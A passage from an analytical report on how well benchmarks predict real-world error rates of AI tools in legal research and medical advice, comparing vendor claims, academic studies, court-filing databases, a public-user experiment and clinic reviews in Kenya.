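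In a reply on the Thomson Reuters blog, Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, wrote that these results differed dramatically from the company's own. Its tests used hundreds of "real-world legal research questions". Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. He put accuracy at about 90% "based on how our customers use it". Dahn suggested that the study found more errors partly because it included types of question the company very rarely or never sees.

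Chance cannot explain the gap. With 202 questions, the 95% confidence interval around the study's 42% accuracy figure runs from about 35% to 49%. If Thomson Reuters used 300 questions, the interval around its 90% figure would run from about 86% to 93%. Refusals cannot explain the gap either, even if the company left them out, because excluding incomplete answers raises Westlaw's accuracy in the study only to 56%.

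### The mix of questions

Customers ask a different mix of questions than the study did, but changing the mix alone can't move the overall rate below the lowest category rate or above the highest. These are Westlaw's results by category.

| Category | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 36 of 80 (45%) | 17 (21%) | 27 (34%) |
| Jurisdiction or time-specific | 31 of 70 (44%) | 10 (14%) | 29 (41%) |
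| False premise | 16 of 22 (73%) | 1 (5%) | 5 (23%) |
| Factual recall | 2 of 30 (7%) | 23 (77%) | 5 (17%) |

No mix of the four question categories gives Westlaw an accuracy above 73% or a hallucination rate below 17%. Westlaw was most accurate on the false-premise questions, which are probably the least like everyday research, so removing them lowers its accuracy. These were also the only questions for which the researchers accepted a reply that no relevant authority could be found. Without the false-premise and factual recall questions, Westlaw's accuracy is 45% and its hallucination rate rises to 37%.

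The four categories contain 15 smaller groups, and Westlaw did far worse on some than on others. It reached 90% accuracy on only one group, which consists of two questions about a judge who does not exist. It gave only three accurate answers to the 30 questions about local court rules and how one Supreme Court case treated another. Suppose customers never ask these 30 questions either. Excluding them leaves 120 questions on bar exam problems, legal rules and doctrines, Supreme Court issues, disagreements between appeals courts and changes in the law. Westlaw was accurate on 64 of them (53%) and hallucinated on 48 (40%).

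Reweighting assumes that customers' questions are as hard as the study's questions of the same type, but they may well be easier. Thirty of the study's questions come from issues that the Supreme Court agreed to decide, and Magesh and colleagues say they designed the whole set to be challenging. A lawyer who asks when a limitation period expires may have a far better chance of a sound answer. But difficulty doesn't explain all of the hallucinations. Westlaw hallucinated on nine of the study's 20 questions about well-established rules, such as the four factors that decide whether copying is fair use. GPT-4, which had no documents to consult, hallucinated on one of them.

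### What counted as an error

Thomson Reuters also marked answers differently. It told the news site Artificial Lawyer (*Thomson Reuters*) that it considers an answer's overall helpfulness and the potential harm of any inaccuracy, and that inaccuracies often appear beside the right answer. If an answer listed the four fair use factors correctly but misstated what a court decided about one of them, Magesh and colleagues would count it as hallucinated, while a lawyer judging its helpfulness might pass it.

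Research on other systems makes the company's point plausible. When Das and colleagues tested BM25 with GPT-5 on generated civil code questions, 11 of the 14 hallucinated answers contained just one bad claim. Those answers may have been mostly sound, but the one bad claim could have been the answer to the question.

To reach 90% accuracy, the company's lawyers would have had to grade much more leniently than the study did. If they had passed every answer that Magesh and colleagues called hallucinated, Westlaw's accuracy on all 202 questions would have been 75%, and it could go higher only if they also passed some incomplete answers, such as correct ones without citations. On the 120 questions left after the most generous selection above, 90% accuracy means 108 acceptable answers, so the lawyers would have had to pass 44 of the 48 answers the study called hallucinated.

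The markers are unlikely to have been that lenient, given the errors that Magesh and colleagues describe. Westlaw's tool several times stated the opposite of what courts, including the US Supreme Court, had held. It also reported that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which a state court cannot do. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. The gap therefore most likely came from both easier questions and more lenient marking, but there is no way to tell from the published figures how much each contributed.

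Different uses of the word "hallucination" added to the confusion. Thomson Reuters told Artificial Lawyer that it had traditionally used the term only for fabrications, which it rarely saw in AI-Assisted Research. Magesh and colleagues also count citations to real cases that do not support the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that graders should check whether the cited authority supports the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and stage of proceedings.

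Misused cases are a practical problem for lawyers. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes asking the Westlaw and Lexis tools about matters such as temporary insanity in Missouri. The answers sounded reasonable but often misdescribed the cases they cited, which the lawyer discovered only by reading the cases.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Thomson Reuters did not publish its questions, the answers or its marking instructions. It described the questions as the type that its customers ask, which could mean a random sample from its logs or questions that its staff wrote to resemble customers' questions. A random sample could support an estimate of the error rate in use, whereas questions written by staff would be synthetic, like the study's, though perhaps more typical of what customers ask.

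When Artificial Lawyer asked Thomson Reuters whether it would publish its tests, the company said it was committed to transparency and was discussing a group to develop shared benchmarks. Magesh and colleagues released half of their questions, with the answers and marks, and withheld the rest to keep them out of future models' training data. Other lawyers can therefore dispute how those answers were marked, but nobody outside Thomson Reuters can do this for the tests behind its 90% figure.

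### What the 33% can support

Magesh and colleagues write that their estimate is "not meant to be an unbiased estimate of the (unknown) population-level rate", meaning the error rate in practice. They give three reasons why that rate is hard to estimate. Only the vendors know what their customers ask. Those questions are changing quickly, because lawyers are still working out what AI is suitable for. The questions also depend on how reliable lawyers believe the tools to be.

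The last problem would remain even if the vendors opened their logs. Lawyers who believe an advertisement that a tool never errs may ask it harder questions, and its error rate in use will rise. If they then read a critical study and keep to simple questions, the rate will fall, although the tool has not changed. Vendors can also influence use with good warnings, which steer lawyers away from questions a tool handles badly. Thomson Reuters put a notice on the tool's homepage that it could produce inaccuracies, and Dahn suggested in reply that such products could be more explicit about their limitations.

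The claim that legal research tools are free of hallucinations is still false. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", but Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations in 34 of Lexis+ AI's 202 answers. Unusual questions can refute such a claim as well as ordinary ones can. LexisNexis could defend its wording in a narrow sense, because a false answer can still link to a real case. When asked about the notable opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI gave a false answer with a working link to a real case that another judge had decided. Thomson Reuters acknowledged to Artificial Lawyer that all such models hallucinate, even with RAG.

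The study also offers fairly good evidence that Lexis+ AI was the more reliable of the two main products in spring 2024. It hallucinated less often than Westlaw in all four categories of question (20% against 34% on general research, and 19% against 41% on jurisdiction and time-specific questions), so its overall rate would be lower with any mix of them. Some smaller groups of questions are exceptions. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on eight of the 20 questions about how one Supreme Court case treated another, and Westlaw on five, though another 13 of Westlaw's answers were incomplete.

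### Other tests of legal AI

Hallucination rates varied with the question set in other legal studies too. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl et al., 2024) asked general-purpose models over 800,000 templated questions about federal court cases. Hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*. A later version of GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions in *Hallucination-Free?*. LLRX also describes a 2025 study that asked about the same legal scenarios in different cities and found rates of 45% for Los Angeles and 61% for Sydney.

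Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, used questions closer to everyday legal work. For its *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss supplied 200 research questions of the types they considered most typical of private practice. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing which product each came from. Three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT with web search scored 80%.

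These scores support Thomson Reuters's argument that ordinary questions produce far fewer errors than the Stanford set, but only weakly, because the products were different and more than a year newer. Vals AI also gave partial credit, so a score of 80% does not mean that 80% of answers were free of errors. Each question came with an instruction about which jurisdiction to search, and the products could not ask for more information. A lawyer who forgets to name the state might get a worse answer.

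Vals AI's published results do not include the products that Magesh and colleagues tested. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders are missing. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. If vendors tend to withdraw after poor results, the published scores will make legal AI look more accurate than it is.

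*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, March 2026), which shares an author with *Hallucination-Free?*, tested newer Westlaw and Lexis tools that compare the laws of all 50 states. The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state helps unemployed people start a business while they receive benefits. The correct answers came from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor compile every year. Westlaw's tool agreed with the survey on 58% of questions and the Lexis tool on 64%. A tool that always answered yes would have scored 50%.

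Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions listed in the survey, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong according to the survey. The Lexis tool made the opposite mistake, finding only 29% of the provisions. Westlaw's 300-character input limit may explain part of its result, because the researchers had to shorten the background to each question.

The survey itself contained errors. Afane and colleagues also tested STARA, a tool their own group had built, and checked the cases where it disagreed with the survey. Many were laws that the government's lawyers had missed, and correcting for these raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers did not make the same corrections for the commercial products, which had produced too many errors to check. Because the corrections affect about 9% of the answers, Westlaw's accuracy could be anywhere from 49% to 67%, and Lexis's from 55% to 73%.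 Both would still be far less accurate than STARA, but their ranking relative to each other could change.

These figures are consistent with Vals AI's, because statutory surveys are unusually hard. Every participant, including the lawyers, struggled with the one 50-state question Vals AI included.

Newer models do not necessarily make fewer errors of every kind. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 produced more of them than the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024. Some serious errors also fall outside any definition of hallucination. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes how the legal AI company Harvey tested AI-written briefs and found that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong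 arguments from earlier filings.

A tool's error rate also differs from the error rate in a lawyer's finished work. In a 2025 randomised trial that LLRX summarises, 127 law students completed legal tasks with Vincent AI (a RAG tool), OpenAI's o1-preview or no AI. Students who used Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as those without AI, while those who used o1-preview produced more. This lends some support to the view that retrieval helps, though practising lawyers under time pressure may check less carefully than students in a trial.

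### Errors that reach the courts

Court records contain errors from real use. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes a few cases in which AI use was only alleged. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that over 800 involve licensed lawyers.

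Some entries name specialist tools. In April 2026 alone, the database lists invented cases in filings that lawyers had prepared with Thomson Reuters's AI assistant, CoCounsel, or with LexisNexis products. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) discusses *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in briefs prepared with CoCounsel, although the cases cited were real. If these attributions are right, lawyers using specialist tools still file hallucinated material, but these examples don't show how often.

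A rate would need a denominator, the number of filings that people prepare with AI, and nobody has counted those. The number of recorded cases depends on five things:

cases = filings × share prepared with AI × share of those with a hallucination × share of hallucinations that the filer misses × share that a court notices and writes about

Reliable tools that are widely used could produce the same number of cases as unreliable tools that are rarely used. Invented cases are probably overrepresented, because anyone can detect one by looking up the citation, while detecting a misused case requires reading it.

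Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Robert reports that cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. Use of AI is probably growing, since 96% of summer associates in a survey that Hicks cites said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If AI-assisted filings had doubled while cases fell by a fifth, cases per filing would have dropped by 60%. But lawyers could have produced the same drop by checking their citations more carefully after reading about the penalties, even if the tools had not improved.

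Some of the decline may also disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of 712 at the end of 2025. Subtracting the four quarterly figures for 2026 from the latest total leaves 944 from earlier years. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, the database has gained about 230 older decisions since the end of 2025, an increase of a third. The fall between the first and third quarters of 2026 was only 19%, so late additions of that size could erase it.

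## Do tests on written health questions predict errors with real patients and clinicians?

Court records include only errors that somebody noticed. Medical researchers have come closer to measuring errors in actual use, because clinics keep notes from each visit and doctors can review the software's advice afterwards. Researchers have also run experiments in which members of the public, not test authors, questioned a chatbot.

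Someone who feels ill may leave out a symptom that a test author would include, suggest the wrong cause, mention a new fact three messages later, or misunderstand a correct reply. Any of these can lead to a bad decision, but not all of them involve a hallucination. If a man with chest pain doesn't mention that it spreads to his arm, a chatbot's advice about indigestion may contain no false statement.

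### An experiment with 1,298 members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues, an Oxford-based team, tested how well people in the UK could use chatbots to decide what to do about a medical problem (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

1. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as gallstones and pneumonia, and agreed on the right level of care for each. The five levels ran from self-care to an ambulance.
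2. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The researchers combined their lists.
3. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before answering) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a health website.
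4. Participants read a scenario that described them as the patient. They chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Those with a chatbot had to consult it at least once.
5. Each group produced 600 responses, with no more than two from any participant. A response was right about conditions if at least one of those it named was on the doctors' list.

The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and the same two questions, with no participant involved. The table compares these answers with what the models mentioned in conversations with participants.

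| Model | Right level of care, alone | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition, in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users but was significantly more likely to name a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds. If a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, the control group's share would be about 47%.

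The participants were people paid £2.25 to work from written scenarios, not patients. They had none of the pain or fear that might make a sick person describe symptoms better or worse, and they could copy from a tidy written account, which real patients don't have.

These percentages also don't measure hallucination, because the outcome was the participant's decision. A participant could read a flawless answer and wrongly stay at home, or ignore an invented fact and correctly call an ambulance. The experiment still shows that a test on complete written cases can give a badly wrong estimate of how well people will do with the same model.

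### Where the correct answers got lost

Part of the loss occurred before the model answered. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Participants mentioned other symptoms later in seven of those 16 conversations, sometimes because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

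With only thirty transcripts, the share of conversations that began with incomplete information could be anywhere from about a third to nearly three-quarters.

Several participants also asked mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which left the model little room to raise other causes. One participant seems to have deliberately withheld information to check the model's suggestions against it later.

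The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details. In two others, the model gave too much weight to a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. One reply recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and Australia's emergency line, although the participants lived in the UK.

Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words: a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset matters to the diagnosis, so leaving it out may have contributed to the wrong advice, but a severe headache with a stiff neck was already a reason for urgency. A written test case would almost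 certainly have included the sudden onset, so it would have missed this failure.

Participants also failed to use some of the correct answers the models gave them. The models mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two-thirds of conversations, but participants named one only about half as often. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were on the list, so they were barely better than chance at picking the right suggestions. A wrong suggestion in a list of possible causes isn't necessarily a hallucination, since doctors also consider conditions they later rule out, but such a list is little help to someone who can't tell which condition fits.

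The ranking of the models may also change. Command R+ named a relevant condition least often when tested alone and most often in conversation. The differences in conversation are small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that Command R+ was better with people. But it also gives no reason to trust that the ranking from testing the models alone holds in conversation.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

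Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. One test used questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. The researchers selected 236 that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios, then compared each model's score on a topic with participants' results on the matching scenario.

The exam scores were higher than participants' scores for the level of care in 26 of 30 comparisons, and higher for relevant conditions in all 30. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of participants got the scenario right. Different averages are unsurprising, because answering multiple-choice questions and deciding whether to go to hospital are different tasks. The more serious problem is that exam scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' results, since a test that overestimates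 performance could still have been used to identify the topics on which people would struggle. However, some of the exam scores are imprecise because only six questions covered tinnitus and ten covered bleeding around the brain.

For the second test, GPT-4o played the patient. The researchers gave it a scenario, told it to use plain language and short messages, and had it consult each of the three models ten times per scenario. Across these 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right level of care in 57.3% of cases. They named a relevant condition in 60.7%, nearly twice as often as people did.

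In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never. Human participants varied far more, as people do when they notice different symptoms and trust a chatbot to different degrees.

The simulation predicted the difficulty of individual scenarios weakly at best. For GPT-4o, when simulated patients scored 10 percentage points higher on one scenario than on another for the level of care, real people scored about 3 points higher. Simulated scores for relevant conditions did not predict people's scores with any of the models. The margins of error are wide because each model had only ten scenarios, and noise in the simulated scores would also weaken the relationship. A larger simulation might predict somewhat better, but confirming that would still require real participants.

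Wang and colleagues also found that simulated users behave differently from people, though they studied everyday tasks. This difference may also affect HalluHard's medical results, because a model writes the follow-up questions.

### Health questions from the public

Researchers can collect real health questions without running an experiment, because the public sends them to medical libraries and websites. Agarwal, Jin and colleagues describe *MEDHALU* (ICWSM 2026) as a study of hallucinations in answers to real-world healthcare queries. They took their questions from three existing datasets.

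| Dataset | Questions | Who wrote them | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthQA | 1,141 | Medical experts, from articles on a health website | 7.7 words |
| LiveQA | 246 | Members of the public, writing to the US National Library of Medicine | 41.8 words |
| MedicationQA | 690 | Members of the public, mostly about drugs | 6.9 words |

More than half of the questions are therefore synthetic. A typical one from HealthQA asks for the symptoms of tonsillitis. In LiveQA, an airport worker who meets hundreds of people a day asks when it will be safe to return to work after shingles. The answer depends on the worker's rash and stage of illness, which the question doesn't describe. But authentic questions can also be short, and those in MedicationQA are even shorter than the experts' questions.

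Agarwal and colleagues produced the hallucinations deliberately, by giving GPT-3.5 each question with its correct answer and telling it to write a plausible but incorrect one. They used separate instructions for answers that contradicted established facts, contradicted themselves or failed to address the question. The dataset has 1,539 hallucinated answers and 538 without hallucinations. That 74% share is a result of the dataset's design, so it can't show how often GPT-3.5 would mislead the public. Some of these answers would not count as hallucinations in this report, because an answer can fail to address the question without saying anything false.

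Thirty people with degrees in medicine or health checked a sample of 500 answers, with three people marking each answer. Thirty people without such training judged a sample of the same size. Both groups' scores give equal weight to hallucinated and sound answers, and a score of 1 means perfect detection.

| Who judged the answers | HealthQA | LiveQA | MedicationQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medically trained people | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
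| People without medical training | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Both groups did best on the questions experts had written and worst on the long messages in LiveQA. The LiveQA sample is small, and the questions differ in subject as well as origin, so the cause is uncertain. But the pattern matters for estimates based on written questions, because errors in answers to messy messages may be harder to catch, both for the person asking and for the evaluator counting errors.

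The paper is useful for testing software that detects hallucinations. To measure the natural hallucination rate on the same questions, a researcher would have to ask a model to answer them normally and have doctors mark its answers.

### HealthBench and its successor

OpenAI's HealthBench is closer to a conversation than an exam is. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that its 5,000 conversations simulate exchanges between a chatbot and either a member of the public or a clinician. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians to design it. Some of the conversations were generated synthetically, and others came from people trying to make models fail. OpenAI selected them for difficulty, so they are not a sample of what people ask ChatGPT about their health.

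Physicians wrote a marking scheme for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in all. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication and other qualities, so a model can lose marks for leaving out a useful warning even if everything it says is true. The score is therefore not an accuracy rate. On HealthBench Hard, a more difficult subset, OpenAI reports a score of 0.0% for GPT-4o but, in a separate chart of hallucinations, an error rate of only 15.8%.

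A higher score does not guarantee fewer hallucinations either. The model o3 scored higher than gpt-5-main on HealthBench Hard (31.6% against 25.5%), but its hallucination rate on these conversations was more than three times as high (12.9% against 3.6%).

*HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), released in April 2026, comes closer to clinical work. It uses conversations that physicians wrote with ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical staff. The conversations cover advice on patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. At least three physicians worked on the marking scheme for each conversation.

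The 525 tasks in the benchmark are still not a random sample of use. The team chose them from 15,079 candidates and oversampled conversations difficult for recent OpenAI models, making these about 3.5 times as common as in the original pool. In about a third of the tasks, the physician was deliberately trying to expose a weakness. The rest reflect what clinicians bring to ChatGPT, but the selection changed their proportions.

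Overrepresenting difficult conversations can greatly raise the measured error rate. Suppose they make up 10% of the candidate pool, and a system errs on 20% of them and 1% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 2.9%. If they make up 35% of the benchmark, the same system's error rate there is about 7.7%. Correcting for this selection would recover the 2.9%, but that rate applies to the candidate pool, which may differ from what clinicians ask in general.

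ChatGPT for Clinicians got very different results on a benchmark and in trial conversations with doctors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the product scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional, while doctors who tried it in 6,924 conversations before launch rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. Human physicians scored 43.7 on the benchmark, with unlimited time and access to the web. Subtracting a benchmark score from 100 doesn't give an error rate, so the product's 59.0 doesn't mean that it errs in 41% of answers, just as the physicians' 43.7 doesn't mean that they are wrong more than half the time.

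The 99.6% figure is closer to a real-world rate. According to a company statement quoted by TechTarget, physician advisers tested these conversations "in their daily work across clinical care, documentation, and research". But the advisers were helping to develop the product, and they may have asked different questions from its eventual users. They may also have missed errors that a reviewer with more time would find. If they overlooked wrong answers that looked sound in just 1% of conversations, the true error rate would be more than three times the reported 0.4%.

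### Reviews of advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has provided some of the best evidence from live use. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and are not physicians, see most of its patients. In February 2024, Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its medical records. A clinical officer could press a button during a visit to send the patient's notes to GPT-4o and get advice on diagnosis and treatment.

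In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed GPT-4o's advice from July to September 2024. They randomly sampled visits in which the clinical officer had requested a comprehensive consultation, balancing the sample by patients' age. A panel of trained Kenyan physicians assessed 1,469 of these visits, using the original notes, GPT-4o's response and the final notes.

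They found hallucinations, which they defined as fabricated or clinically inaccurate information, in 50 responses, or 3.4% (95% confidence interval 2.5% to 4.5%). Because the visits were a random sample of one kind of use, this figure comes close to the real-world rate R for a particular system, group of users and period. It doesn't cover the three other kinds of request the tool handles, such as a short summary, or visits in which the clinical officer chose not to use the tool.

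A written test could easily miss the causes of these errors. Fourteen of the 50 hallucinations involved misidentified drugs or abbreviations. For example, GPT-4o expanded "FGC", which the clinical officers used for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". Eight more came from misread measurements. One response treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although it can be normal at Nairobi's altitude. Test questions written in full sentences about patients at sea level would not reveal either problem.

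Another eight responses contradicted the notes. In one case, the notes did not mention whether a patient was dehydrated, and this gap led GPT-4o to hallucinate that there were no signs of dehydration. The physicians rated 23% of the original notes as totally inadequate or in need of significant improvement, so the tool often worked from a poor account of the patient.

Potentially harmful advice was more common than hallucination. The reviewers found it in 115 responses (7.8%) and considered 37 of these a major concern. Inappropriate medication was the most frequent problem, followed by failure to mention an important possible diagnosis. An answer that omits a diagnosis may contain no false statement, so a clinic that tracked only hallucinations would miss it.

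The clinical officers fully or partly adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%), but acted on only 22% of the beneficial ones. A later audit of the 37 major concerns suggests one reason. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes, so following the advice required no change. Many were also judgement calls, and one reviewer had raised 10 of the 37. Follow-up reviews found no harm to patients.

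*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier internal audit with a much more favourable result. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases from the first version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice in the 99 that had enough documentation to assess. If the true rate had been 7.8%, the chance of finding none would have been less than one in 1,000, or about 8% if only major concerns counted, at a rate of 2.5%. The instructions or the mix of visits may have changed between the two reviews, but the reviewers probably also applied different standards. Even a random sample of real use gives a doubtful error rate when physicians disagree about what is harmful.

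### The same model on benchmarks and in use

GPT-4o has now appeared in each of these settings, so its results can be placed side by side.

| Setting | Measure | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Marks earned | 32.0% |
| HealthBench Hard | Hallucination rate | 15.8% |
| Oxford scenarios, model alone | Named a relevant condition | 94.7% |
| Oxford scenarios, with participants | Mentioned a relevant condition | 65.7% |
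| Penda clinics | Responses with a hallucination | 3.4% |
| Penda clinics | Responses with potentially harmful advice | 7.8% |

The hallucination rate on HealthBench Hard is more than four times the rate at Penda. The comparison is rough because different people or programs graded the answers, the model's version and instructions may have differed, and OpenAI's chart is unclear about whether its error rate counts claims or whole answers. But a higher rate is to be expected on HealthBench Hard, because its conversations were chosen for difficulty.

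A narrower comparison supports the same conclusion. On HealthBench conversations that required adapting to local conditions, such as the drugs available in a poorer country, OpenAI reports that GPT-4o failed to do so in 13.7% of cases. At Penda, the reviewers judged that 316 visits involved such constraints, and GPT-4o's advice was unsuitable in seven of them (2.2%).

For the public, the written test erred in the opposite direction, underestimating errors. In the Oxford scenarios, GPT-4o identified conditions almost perfectly when it worked alone, but much less reliably when people used it. A clinical officer's notes contain measurements and examination findings, while a member of the public has to decide what to mention. No single correction to GPT-4o's benchmark results would therefore work for both clinical officers and the public.

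A later Kenyan benchmark shows how written cases can leave out problems that arise in clinics. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, on 507 scenarios that Kenyan nurses had written. Before the test, clinicians removed scenarios that were incomplete or otherwise unsuitable. This is reasonable for an exam, but the notes at Penda show that incomplete accounts are common in practice.

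Family physicians gave the models' answers average ratings of 4.54 to 4.81 out of 5 for low likelihood of harm, and Kenyan doctors' answers 3.68. These averages don't show how often an answer was dangerous. A model would average 4.72 if 7% of its answers were rated 1 and the rest 5, but also if 28% were rated 4, the rest 5, and none were dangerous.

High ratings on written cases also don't ensure that patients recover more often. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a later version of AI Consult, which many of the researchers behind the Penda review ran in 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinical officers had the tool and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose clinical officers did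 not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

Experts in the trial also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that accompanied the tool's most serious warnings and rated 4.2% as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. The sample included only visits in which the software had detected a serious problem, so 4.2% is not the tool's overall error rate. The experts objected far more often to how clinical officers used the advice, judging the decision to follow or reject it unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

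### Whether newer models close the gap

All the models in the Oxford experiment date from 2024, and several generations have followed. One reply to the experiment is that a better model will ask for important information when it is missing, as a doctor would. Its answers should then resemble those it gives to complete written cases, and tests on such cases would better predict how it performs in real use.

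There is some evidence for this. On HealthBench Hard, OpenAI measured a hallucination rate of 1.6% for gpt-5-thinking, a tenth of GPT-4o's. In the Oxford transcripts, some participants provided more symptoms when a model asked. Penda's redesigned tool also shows that prompting for information can work in a clinic. It ran automatically during visits and issued a warning if, for example, vital signs were missing. Korom and colleagues, whose study OpenAI funded, compared visits by clinical officers with and without this version. Independent physicians found that officers who had it made 32% fewer errors in history-taking and examination and 16% fewer in diagnosis.

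That improvement required more than a capable model. In the first weeks, clinical officers who could see the warnings left about as many serious problems unresolved as those who could not. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell from 35–40% to 20% only after Penda made the tool more reliable, coached staff and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. Clinical officers can also take a temperature or examine a patient when the software prompts them for information, while a person at home may not have it or may not understand why it matters.

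Better questions would also solve only the first of the two problems in the Oxford experiment. The second is that participants named a relevant condition about half as often as the models mentioned one. Suppose a new model asks such good questions that it mentions a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, but users still name one in only half of those. Just under 48% of users would then name a relevant condition, about as many as in the control group. A model could do better by giving one clear recommendation instead of a list, but an evaluator would have to test that with people.

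Bean and colleagues say that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but that it is unclear whether people will do better with them. Simulated patients are a poor way to find out, because they got much better results from the older models than people did. A chatbot that asks excellent questions will look even better if the simulated patient has the full case description and answers every question.

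## How can evaluators tell which legal and medical answers are wrong?

Penda's quality team found no unsafe advice in its sample of visits, while a panel of physicians later found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of the visits it reviewed. The two groups probably judged by different standards. Every error rate depends on such judgements, and mistaken ones distort the rate most when errors are rare. Suppose markers catch every hallucination but also wrongly fail 5% of sound answers. They would then measure a true rate of 40% as 43%, and a true rate of 3% as 8%.

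### Why legal answers are hard to mark

A legal statement can be true one year and false the next. Magesh and colleagues give an example in which Lexis+ AI described the test for abortion restrictions that the US Supreme Court set in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The tool cited a real later case that explained the test and had not been overturned, but the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* itself in 2022, two years before the tool answered.

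Evaluators also have to know which courts outrank which. Westlaw's tool correctly described a decision by three judges of a federal appeals court about the interest on clients' money, but attributed it to a larger group of the court's judges, who had overruled the three.

Even an evaluator who opens a cited case can misjudge whether it supports the claim. According to an answer generated by Westlaw's tool, the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' rights in the digital content they created in the game Second Life. The opinion contains words to that effect, but the court was describing an announcement by the company that ran the game. An evaluator who searched the opinion for the phrase would find it and might mark the answer correct.

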